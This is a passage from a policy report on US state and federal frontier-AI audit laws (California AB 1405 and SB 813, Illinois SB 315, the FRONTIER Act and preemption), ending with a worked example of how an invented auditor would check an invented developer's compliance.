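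AB 1405, the bill to register auditors, nearly failed on its own. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and the Assembly passed it with 62 votes. Two Senate policy committees also approved it, 11–1 and 11–2. The California Senate Appropriations Committee then reported in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that running the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. According to FastDemocracy (2025), the committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, stopping it for the year.

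Cost was probably a large part of the reason, since an appropriations committee's job is to judge what bills will cost. The bill let the agency recover its costs through enrollment fees, but few auditors were likely to enroll at first. If 50 had enrolled, the agency would have had to charge each of them $100,000 a year to cover even the lower estimate.

A register would also have had little use under the early bill, which covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no such requirement yet existed. The bill's supporters were preparing for audit mandates in other bills. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, also expected proposed privacy regulations to lead many companies to seek qualified auditors.

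A California bill can carry over into the second year of a two-year session, so AB 1405 could still pass in 2026. On June 17 that year, Bauer-Kahan and McNerney announced that they would amend their bills to work together, MLex reported in *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). AB 1405 would set up the register, and SB 813 would supply standards and identify the most expert auditors. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment organization, supported the two bills as companions in its letter *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026).

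The partnership gave AB 1405 a clearer purpose, and legislators widened it to cover voluntary audits as well as required ones. They also delayed the register's opening from 2027 to 2029, which put off most of the work. Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026, and CalMatters lists AB 1405 as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes.

OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua, even though the Business Software Alliance's letter against SB 813 names OpenAI among its members. A trade association's opposition therefore doesn't show that every large developer in it agrees. Most of the alliance's members sell business software. A frontier law would never cover them, but they might well face pressure to audit their products.

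### Audit clauses in other California bills

Several California bills on narrower uses of AI also contained audit clauses. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813 lists these bills and gives their status as of July 1, 2026.

| Bill | Subject | Audit clause | Position on July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1018 | Automated systems that make or assist consequential decisions about people | Still in the bill | Awaiting a Senate floor vote |
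| SB 503 | Biased AI in health care | In an earlier version only | Awaiting an Assembly floor vote |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | In an earlier version | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots and suicide prevention | In an earlier version only | Enacted in 2025 |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119 | Companion chatbot safety | Still in both bills | Moving through the legislature |

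As with SB 53, legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 243 and kept its other duties. AB 2023 and SB 1119 took a different approach to the shortage of auditors. Each bill would create demand for auditors by requiring annual audits of companion chatbots, and would have the attorney general set professional standards for the auditors.

AB 1018, AB 2023 and SB 1119 had until the end of August to pass both houses. When Newsom signed the two auditor laws on September 9, CIO Dive described audit requirements as a future possibility, which suggests that none of the three bills had become law with its audit requirements intact by then. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

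The number of audit clauses in California partly reflects one legislator's persistence. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1018, AB 1064 and AB 1405, co-authored AB 2023 with another member, and chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53. These bills are therefore not independent tests of what legislators will accept.

### Why Illinois succeeded

Only four of the bills proposed requiring audits of frontier developers in general, and only Illinois enacted the requirement. With one success, almost anything unusual about Illinois can look like the cause. The failures are more useful, because a single failed requirement can show that a favourable condition was not enough by itself.

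| Bill | What the auditor would check | Money threshold | Time to prepare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Compliance with safety duties, including reasonable care | Over $100 million to train the model | About 16 months from passage | Governor vetoed the bill |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Compliance with safety duties, including a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | 90 days after becoming law | Legislators removed the clause |
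| SB 53, as amended in July 2025 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Over $100 million in annual revenue | More than 4 years | Legislators removed the clause |
| SB 315, as passed | Compliance with the developer's framework and publication duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | About 19 months from passage | Enacted |

The audit clause was dropped from SB 53 even though it gave developers and auditors more than twice as long to prepare as Illinois did. A delay may still help, because it addresses the complaint that no auditors exist and defers the cost. But legislators can also easily drop a requirement that is years away, since nobody has begun to rely on it.

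Limiting what the audit covered was not enough to get it passed either. SB 53 would have had auditors check only a company's own promises, and legislators still removed the clause. The effect of limiting which companies were covered is harder to assess, because Illinois had the highest revenue threshold of the four. California and New York adopted the same $500 million threshold in their final laws without requiring audits, so the threshold clearly didn't lead them to add any. It may have made the Illinois audit easier to accept by limiting it to companies that could afford it.

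The California working group's authority was also not enough to keep the audit requirement in SB 53. The committee cited the group's report when it added the requirement, which was removed within three months. McNerney later used the same report to support a voluntary law, SB 813. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the bill as putting one of the group's primary recommendations into law. Legislators could cite the group in support of a strong bill or a weak one because it had endorsed outside assessment without asking for an audit mandate. Its report did more to justify legislating after the veto of SB 1047 than to settle what the law should require.

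Support from developers fits the record better. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI supported California's two auditor laws. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic was asking for "light-touch" transparency rules and had not called for compulsory audits. Legislators who worry about driving companies away can more easily vote for a bill that two of the largest ones favour.

However, the companies may have endorsed SB 315 because legislators already supported it. A developer that expects a bill to pass has good reason to endorse it, especially if doing so gives it a chance to be heard on the details. The final vote of 110–0 also suggests that the House would have passed the bill without either company's support. That support could have mattered more in May, while Edly-Allen was still amending the bill, but the votes can't show what she would have written without it.

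Opinion about the risks was also changing. By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that the dangers were no longer hypothetical and that disclosure was not enough. Illinois legislators voted a year after New York's and could copy a template that two other states had tested politically. Even if the companies had stayed silent, the Illinois bill would have had a better chance in 2026 than in 2025.

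California's committee had concluded that the state needed an auditing profession before it could require audits. Illinois passed its audit mandate first, without a register or a list of approved auditors. It is not yet clear whether the mandate will work, because it needs auditors to be available by 2028. Nobody yet knows whether California's register and designated independent verification organizations will make legislators more willing to require audits.

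A legislature that waits for auditors before requiring audits, and for a requirement before recognising auditors, will never do either. Opponents can argue for both delays, and each argument is reasonable by itself. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing field was immature. In August 2026, it called SB 813 premature because California had not yet decided which private companies needed audits.

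The alliance instead proposes that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and run risk management programs. Those measures could improve a company's decisions, but the company would still be evaluating itself.

If legislators in California or New York tried to add the Illinois audit to their existing frontier laws, the result would show more clearly how much developers' support matters. The companies covered and most of the duties would stay the same, so the debate would be about the audit alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amendment and it still failed, their support would look less important than it does now. Developers would find it harder to object to the cost if they were already paying for much the same audit in Illinois.

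## Fitting state audit laws to federal law

Congress could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before the first auditor starts work in 2028. Under the US Constitution, federal law can preempt state law, which means that a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it and that Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. If a federal law set a floor, states could demand more, so the Illinois audit would survive. If it set a ceiling, states could not go further, and the audit might not survive.

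### From a moratorium to a federal audit

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in exchange. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. By November, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that effort also failed.

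President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and to deny some broadband money to states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so these laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

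In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected in a statement on Capitol Releases that the administration wanted to end state laws without even minimal federal safeguards.

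The Great American AI Act, a draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, paired twice-yearly checks by licensed verifiers with preemption that would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper explains that "development" meant what a developer does before deployment, and that the preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

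It was unclear whether the freeze covered the Illinois audit. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, named two California laws that the draft would at least partly displace, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks for AI-generated media. Neither requires an audit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said SB 315 would survive. But an Illinois auditor examines what a developer does before and after release, so a developer could have argued that part of the audit regulated development.

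LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors revised it for seven weeks and introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the draft, but those subjects include audits, and the preemption has no expiry date.

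Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under this bill evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model by emergency order without going to court first. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Whether the bill would override the Illinois audit will depend on the new wording.

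Two competing House proposals appeared on November 19. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer and two colleagues published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also create federal safety requirements for frontier AI but let states adopt stronger ones (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors will probably have to introduce both bills in the next Congress.

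### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the U.S. House text of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting.

| State rule | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Displaced | It is a third-party audit of how a developer manages catastrophic risk |
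| Publishing frameworks and transparency reports | Displaced | They disclose how a developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Reporting incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Displaced | Both fall within the listed areas |
| Following a framework | Unclear | The three areas cover disclosure, checking and reporting, but not the precautions themselves |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably kept | It concerns how employers treat staff |
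| California's auditor register and designation scheme | Probably kept | They put duties on auditors, not developers |
| Protection of children, and general fraud law | Kept | The bill expressly protects both |

The word "new" could cause a dispute, because Illinois could argue that its audit requirement, enacted in 2026, would not be a new obligation under a federal act passed in 2027. However, the bill also bars states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would displace. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

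The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from requiring audits of some companies that are not covered by its own audit requirement. Suppose Dogwood, an invented developer, earned $700 million last year and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but spent only $600 million on AI over the past three years. Illinois would require an audit of Dogwood. The act would override that requirement, even though Dogwood's AI spending is below the $1 billion threshold for the act's own audits.

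States would keep control of their own purchasing. Illinois could, for example, refuse to buy AI systems from developers that had not had an independent audit. A developer that wanted the state's business would then have a reason to hire an auditor, though it could also give up the contract.

State whistleblower laws could become more important if the bill passed. The June draft included protections for employees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

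State attorneys general could no longer enforce their own states' frontier laws but could help enforce the federal one. Those who opted in would receive incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and redacted audit reports. They could also sue a developer that skipped its federal audit. If the US attorney general sued the same developer over the same violation, the state's case would pause. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

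Federal penalties could be much larger than state ones. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasted the June draft's daily fines with the fixed caps in state law, and the July bill keeps daily fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer hired its auditor 60 days late, Illinois could seek at most $1 million for a first violation, while fines under the federal bill could reach $60 million.

### The Illinois audit if the bill passed

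Suppose Congress passed the July text unchanged and the president signed it on June 1, 2027. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so the state duties would end at once, but the federal duties would begin in stages:

- **June 1, 2027:** states can no longer enforce the displaced parts of their frontier laws.
- **November 28, 2027:** the federal channel for reporting incidents is due.
- **January 1, 2028:** the Illinois audit duty would have begun.
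- **June 1, 2028:** large developers must have a federal framework and have hired a compliance auditor.

In this example, the first audit duty would begin five months later than under Illinois law. California's requirement to publish a framework would end a year before the federal one began. For up to six months, developers might have no official channel for reporting incidents under either system. Congress could avoid these gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

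The new federal office might also be slow to start work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical commentary, notes that the June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The July bill establishes the office of the under secretary only through a definition. The annual compliance audit would still start on time because the statute sets its deadline, but slow licensing would delay the adequacy assessments.

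The adequacy assessment would make the federal system stricter overall than the Illinois one for very large developers. Other large developers would face a slightly narrower audit than in Illinois, but penalties would be higher and auditors would have clearer access.

### How Illinois could accept a federal audit

Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's act lets a developer use a federal audit to comply with state law. The state emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet three main conditions:

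- The incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter, although the reports need not go to the state.
- The federal measure must aim to assess, detect or limit catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.
- It must require equivalent or stricter independent audits of the developer's risk assessment and incident reporting.

A developer would then declare that it intended to follow the federal measure. Illinois would treat the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it met the federal requirements. If it failed to meet them, it would also violate Illinois law, so the state could still impose a penalty. The agency must update its guidance if the federal measure stops meeting the conditions.

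This arrangement could spare a developer a second audit while keeping Illinois as an enforcer. It would be most useful alongside a federal law that sets a minimum standard, such as the SAFE AI Act, because a law that preempted state audit requirements would leave no state audit to replace. Section 17 lets the agency designate only federal measures, not an EU code or another state's law.

Even apart from preemption, the FRONTIER Act might not qualify, because its compliance auditor would not separately check whether the developer met the federal deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois officials could reasonably decide that this falls short of an audit of incident reporting. Adding that check to the federal audit would fix the problem with little extra work.

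### Constitutional challenges

Developers or the Justice Department could also challenge state laws in court, even if Congress passed nothing. Trump's 2025 order told the new task force to consider whether state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information.

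The commerce argument is that Illinois would control how a San Francisco company manages a model used in every state. The audit clause does not mention activity in Illinois, but the act's registration rule applies to developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in the state. A challenger could use that difference to argue that the audit clause reaches too far.

The main reply is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to invalidate a law merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. The Illinois audit requirement likewise treats in-state and out-of-state companies the same. A challenger could still argue that the burden clearly outweighs the local benefit, but that would be hard to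 show if an audit costs around $1 million and is required only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Compelled speech is a more serious objection because developers must publish frameworks, risk summaries and audit reports. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements for their services. A statement that a developer ran a test on March 3 is more clearly factual and uncontroversial than a statement that its model poses an acceptable risk to humanity.

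In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule probably forced businesses to give opinions on a contested subject. That decision does not bind the federal courts in Illinois, but judges there could follow its reasoning.

Illinois can reply that its law lets developers describe their own methods and has an auditor check the facts. This makes a compliance audit easier to defend than a required opinion on whether a company's precautions are adequate. If a court objected only to publication, the state could still try to require an audit and a confidential report to officials.

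The AI developer xAI raised the speech argument in December 2025, when it sued California over the state's law on training-data summaries. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Audits raise somewhat different questions, so Illinois can take only limited reassurance from that ruling.

### Using one audit for several sets of rules

A developer could face an Illinois audit, a federal audit and outside testing under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that accept its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip the outside testing if a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment,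 or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator.

The EU code calls for outside testing of the model, while Illinois law calls for an outside check of the company's compliance, so neither report can simply replace the other. But some of the same evidence can be used for both. For example, if outside evaluators in March test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, the Illinois auditor can use their report in the autumn to check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and described the results honestly. The auditor would still need to examine internal controls and the rest of the year's conduct.

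The Illinois and FRONTIER Act audit clauses are much closer to each other. One auditor could gather evidence for both and write a common report, with an extra chapter on the duties that only Illinois includes. Suppose each audit costs $1 million, of which $800,000 pays for gathering evidence that both need. Two separate audits would cost $2 million, but a shared one would cost $1.2 million. It would also take less of scarce specialists' time.

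To share results, the evaluators would need a contract that lets them give their findings to the auditor, and everyone would need to record which version of the model they had examined. Each report should also state which law's questions it answers. With a shared audit, a lenient auditor could mislead several governments at once, though re-checks by a second examiner would reduce that danger.

### One national rule or state experiments

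Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that people's protection should not depend on their zip code, and that developers should have one clear standard instead of dozens. Londono (2026) agrees in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law should replace state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

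A patchwork of state audit requirements is still mostly hypothetical. Only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited, and they must publish the results, so people in other states will benefit too. Concern about a patchwork would be stronger if ten states each required a different auditor to apply different criteria.

A national government, unlike a state, can share classified information about weapons with examiners, deal with foreign governments and stop a dangerous model throughout the country. These advantages are good reasons for a strong federal law, but Congress could pass one without banning state audits.

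State experiments could show what an audit costs, whether enough competent auditors exist and which problems audits find. Congress could then copy what worked. But states are hard to compare on frontier AI because the same few companies operate in all of them. If a developer improves its controls for Illinois, its customers in Texas benefit too, so researchers can't use Texas to see what would have happened without the audit. The first Illinois reports would still provide practical evidence that nobody has now.

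A permanent ceiling would also make federal mistakes harder to correct. If the federal audit proved weak, a state could not add a stricter one, and Congress might take years to act. A federal floor with an equivalence clause like Illinois's would avoid much of the duplication without that risk. If Congress insists on a ceiling, an expiry date like the one in the June draft would at least force Congress to review how the audits had worked before extending the ceiling.

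## Carrying out an audit and acting on its findings

Linden, an invented developer with $4 billion in annual revenue, illustrates how the first Illinois audit might go if Congress leaves the requirement in place. Linden hires an audit firm called Kestrel for 2028.

### Agreeing what the audit covers

Linden and Kestrel first have to choose the period to examine, because the Illinois act doesn't set one. The framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so if Kestrel reported in March 2028, it could test only about two months of compliance. If it waited until the year was over, it could test all of 2028, but the public would see nothing until 2029, and the attorney general might argue that Linden had gone a year without an audit. The two companies settle on January 1 to September 30, with a report in November.

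Other parts of the audit can cover an earlier period. The rules in Section 10 on transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries and misleading statements have no 2028 start date, so they appear to apply from January 1, 2027, which Davis Wright Tremaine gives as the act's effective date. Kestrel could also check Linden's 2027 transparency reports, although the act doesn't clearly require this.

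Linden's older records can also show Kestrel whether a procedure is well established or appeared shortly before the audit, because California has required the company to follow a framework since 2026. If Linden broke a promise in 2027, it would not violate the Illinois framework duty, but publicly claiming that year to have kept the promise could violate the ban on misleading statements.

Latham & Watkins advises developers to write their security rules into the audit contract well in advance. Kestrel should check those rules for anything that would stop it from reporting an emergency. The act doesn't require an auditor to warn officials about an urgent danger, and a strict confidentiality clause could forbid such a warning. Kestrel asks for an exception that lets it contact the state emergency management agency if Linden fails to act.

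### Turning promises into tests

Kestrel has to turn each promise in Linden's framework into a test with a clear result. Linden started from a template. METR (2025) publishes one, which is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and leaves some sections for the company to fill in. How easily Kestrel can test the finished framework depends on what Linden wrote.

| Promise in Linden's framework | Kestrel's test | Result |
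|---|---|---|
| To finish testing for biological risk before releasing a new model | Compare the date of the final test report with the release date | Clear pass or fail |
| To have the head of safety approve every release decision in writing | Look for a signed approval dated before the release | Clear pass or fail |
| To repeat tests after a substantial change to a model | Apply Linden's written rule for what counts as substantial | Clear only if the rule is specific |
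| To make significant progress on protecting model weights | None | Kestrel can list the work done but can't judge whether it was enough |

When Anthropic (2026) revised its published safety goals, it wrote that it expected "significant progress" on a goal it did not expect to complete in the next few months. This describes the plan candidly, but an auditor could not determine how little progress would count as failure.

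Kestrel could accept Linden's own interpretation of a vague promise, but Linden would then almost certainly pass. If Kestrel imposed a stricter one, Linden could fairly object that it had never promised so much. The most honest course is to report that nobody can test the promise, so that readers know the audit doesn't cover it. If Linden offers a more precise interpretation, Kestrel should get it in writing before looking at the evidence and include it in the report.

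A very vague framework may also break the law. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer handles each of the ten topics, including how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If Linden had written only that it uses its judgment, Kestrel could report the missing description as a deviation without deciding what the right rule is.

Kestrel must also work out which version of each promise applied. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. If Linden revised its framework that often, Kestrel would have to match every decision to the version in force when it was made.

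The 30 days that developers have to publish a change make this harder. Suppose Linden drops a test from its framework on June 1, releases a model without the test on June 3 and publishes the new framework on June 30. Linden could argue that it followed its revised framework, and the attorney general could reply that the published version still included the test on June 3. The act doesn't settle which version counts, so Kestrel should report the dates even if it finds no deviation.

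### Checking a sample of decisions

From January to September, Linden made 400 decisions that needed approval under its framework. Six were releases of new models, and the other 394 were smaller changes, such as updates, new tools and wider use inside the company. Kestrel checks a sample of the decision files, because checking all 400 would take one person more than a year and a half of work if each file took a day.

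Suppose 5% of a large number of decisions broke the rules. A single random check would have a 95% chance of finding no breach. The chance that 20 checks would all find none is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Kestrel would need 59 checks to raise that chance to 95%, and many more if breaches were rarer.

| Random checks | Chance of finding a breach if 20% of decisions broke the rules | If 5% did | If 1% did |
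|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** Linden could leave a bad decision off the list it gives Kestrel. Kestrel can look for omissions by comparing the list with server logs of what actually went live.
- **Kestrel recognises every breach it examines.** If it noticed only 70% of them, the chance of finding one in 20 checks would fall from 64% to 51%.
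- **Kestrel picks individual decisions at random.** Suppose it saved time by checking every decision from two randomly chosen weeks out of the 39. If all the breaches happened in one rushed week, it would have only about a 5% chance of choosing that week.
- **The list is much longer than the sample.** For a short list, the formula understates the chance of finding a breach. With 20 breaches among 400 decisions, 20 checks have about a 65% chance of finding one, which is close to the formula's answer.

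A small sample with no violations is also limited evidence of compliance. Even if 14% of decisions broke the rules, a random sample of 20 would contain no violations about 5% of the time. Auditors who report a clean sample should therefore state its size.

Random sampling also gives every decision equal weight, but a skipped test on Linden's most capable model matters more than a late signature on a minor update. So Kestrel checks all six new models and a random 59 of the other 394 decisions.

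Files show what Linden did in particular cases, but Kestrel also has to assess the company's internal controls. Latham & Watkins' examples of controls include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by the board and written procedures for escalating safety incidents. To test an escalation procedure, Kestrel can pick several past incidents and check when each senior person learned of them. Even a well-written procedure has failed if the board heard about a serious incident six weeks late.

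### Judging whether Linden "substantially complied"

Kestrel finds two problems. Linden released one of its six new models in May, nine days before it finished testing the model for biological risk. The completed test showed a low risk. The head of safety approved three of the 59 smaller decisions only after the changes had gone live.

Three out of 59 is about 5%, which suggests around 20 late approvals among all 394 smaller decisions. But the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. Kestrel should report the range so that readers don't mistake the estimate for a count.

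The act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". Linden argues that it followed the rules in about 95% of cases and that the late test found nothing alarming. But Linden released the model before it knew the result, so the good outcome was luck. Accountants usually call an error material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the report. By that standard, the early release is material, because it shows that Linden can release a new model before knowing how dangerous it is. The late approvals are less serious unless they show that anyone can bypass the head of safety.

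The act calls for a "description of whether" the developer substantially complied, so Kestrel doesn't have to give a single yes-or-no answer. It could write that Linden substantially complied with the rules on transparency reports and misleading statements but not with its promise to test new models before release. Separate conclusions are more useful because a single verdict could hide one serious failure among many minor successes.

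### The report and its redactions

The report that Kestrel gives Linden must include:

- whether Linden substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the reason for it and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
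- Kestrel's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information Kestrel reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Kestrel delivers the report on November 15, 2028, so Linden has until December 15 to publish it. Linden must put a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Linden can write the summary itself, so hurried readers may see the company's version of the findings first. The ban on misleading statements limits how favourable that version can be.

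Linden may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It can't redact text just because it is embarrassing or to protect "confidential business information" in general, although it can restrict what Kestrel copies or takes away to protect such information. Linden must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use and for five years afterward.

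A careful redaction would remove the details of the biological test but leave the dates. A reader could still learn that Linden released the model nine days too early. If Linden also removed the dates and the name of the model, the reader would learn only that something had happened in the wrong order.

State officials would have the same difficulty, because the audit clause gives them only the redacted report.

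| Record | What the public sees | What state officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Summary and redacted copy | Redacted copy |
| Kestrel's working papers | Nothing | Nothing, unless they obtain them another way |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | The summaries |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Anonymized, combined information in yearly state reports, due from 2029 | The reports |

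Keeping the working papers private protects Linden's secrets but makes it hard to tell whether Kestrel's audit was thorough. Linden may be franker with the state if the internal-use summaries are confidential, but outside experts then can't point out risks that officials have missed.

The act exempts unredacted audit reports, working papers, incident reports and internal-use reports from public records requests. The exemption for unredacted audit reports suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The act also exempts reports by employees "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. If courts read this apparent drafting mistake literally, employees' reports might be less protected than legislators intended.

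No official reviews Linden's redactions before publication. The attorney general could sue on the grounds that an overly redacted report is not a "compliant document". The following year's auditor can also check the redactions, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10 and the auditor may see the full versions. The auditor could therefore find a bad redaction, but perhaps a year after publication.

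The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the under secretary of commerce the unredacted version of any document a developer publishes with redactions under the bill's transparency rules. Federal or participating state officials could also ask the under secretary to decide within 30 days whether a redaction in an IVO's report removed too much. Illinois could adopt both rules without making any secrets public.

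### After a bad report

Kestrel recommends that Linden set up its release software to block any new model without a finished test report. The act doesn't require Linden to follow the recommendation or even to reply. If Linden does nothing, the next auditor may find the same problem and report it again.

A bad report does not bring an automatic penalty either. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the main civil penalties, would have to prove a violation in court. The act penalizes large developers for:

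- failing to publish or send a required document that meets the act's requirements;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act bans;
- failing to have an independent audit;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow their own framework.

Linden's early release is a failure to follow its framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act doesn't specify whether several breaches found in one audit count separately. Linden would pay at most $1 million if a court treated the early release and the three late approvals as a single violation, and at most $10 million, or 0.25% of its annual revenue, if the court counted four. The estimated 20 late approvals would not add to the total, since the attorney general would have to prove each one.

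The act's penalty section omits retaliation against whistleblowers, although employees may have remedies under other state laws. It also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report faces no penalty under it.

Penalties could make developers less frank with their auditors. An engineer who admits to Kestrel that a test was late may help the attorney general sue. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to their audits. Linden might first pay its lawyers to arrange a practice audit in private. This would be worth the money if Linden used it to fix problems rather than only to learn how to present them.

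Illinois could encourage frankness by promising lower penalties for problems that a developer reports to its auditor and fixes quickly. The attorney general may already have some discretion to do this, because penalties depend on severity, but a written rule would be more reassuring to an engineer deciding whether to report a problem.

### Requiring corrections

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to respond to its IVO's findings. If Linden qualified, the steps would be:

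- **Day 0:** the IVO sends its report to Linden and the under secretary at the same time.
- **By day 14:** Linden tells the IVO what it has done or will do about each recommended correction.
- **Within 7 days of that reply:** the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
- **By day 30:** Linden sends the main findings and the IVO's opinion to the under secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

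This is much better than the Illinois procedure, because Linden could not simply ignore a recommendation and the government would learn whether the IVO was satisfied. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check whether Linden had made the corrections.

However, this part of the bill sets penalties only for missing a step, withholding access or misrepresenting the facts. Linden could reply on time that it disagreed with a correction and would not make it, and the bill itself sets no penalty for that. The under secretary could close this gap, since the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

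The procedure applies only to adequacy assessments. A federal compliance auditor would make recommendations much as Kestrel does, with no deadline for a reply. But the US attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to follow its framework, whereas the Illinois penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Such an order could delay Linden's next release until Linden finished the test it promised.

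### Stopping a release

The Illinois act gives the state no way to block a release because of a bad audit. Linden may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The act leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a release if another law allowed it.

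Proposals for federal law differ on what should stop a release and who should decide.

| Measure or proposal | When a release could be stopped | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Never because of an audit | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary of commerce, with later review in court |
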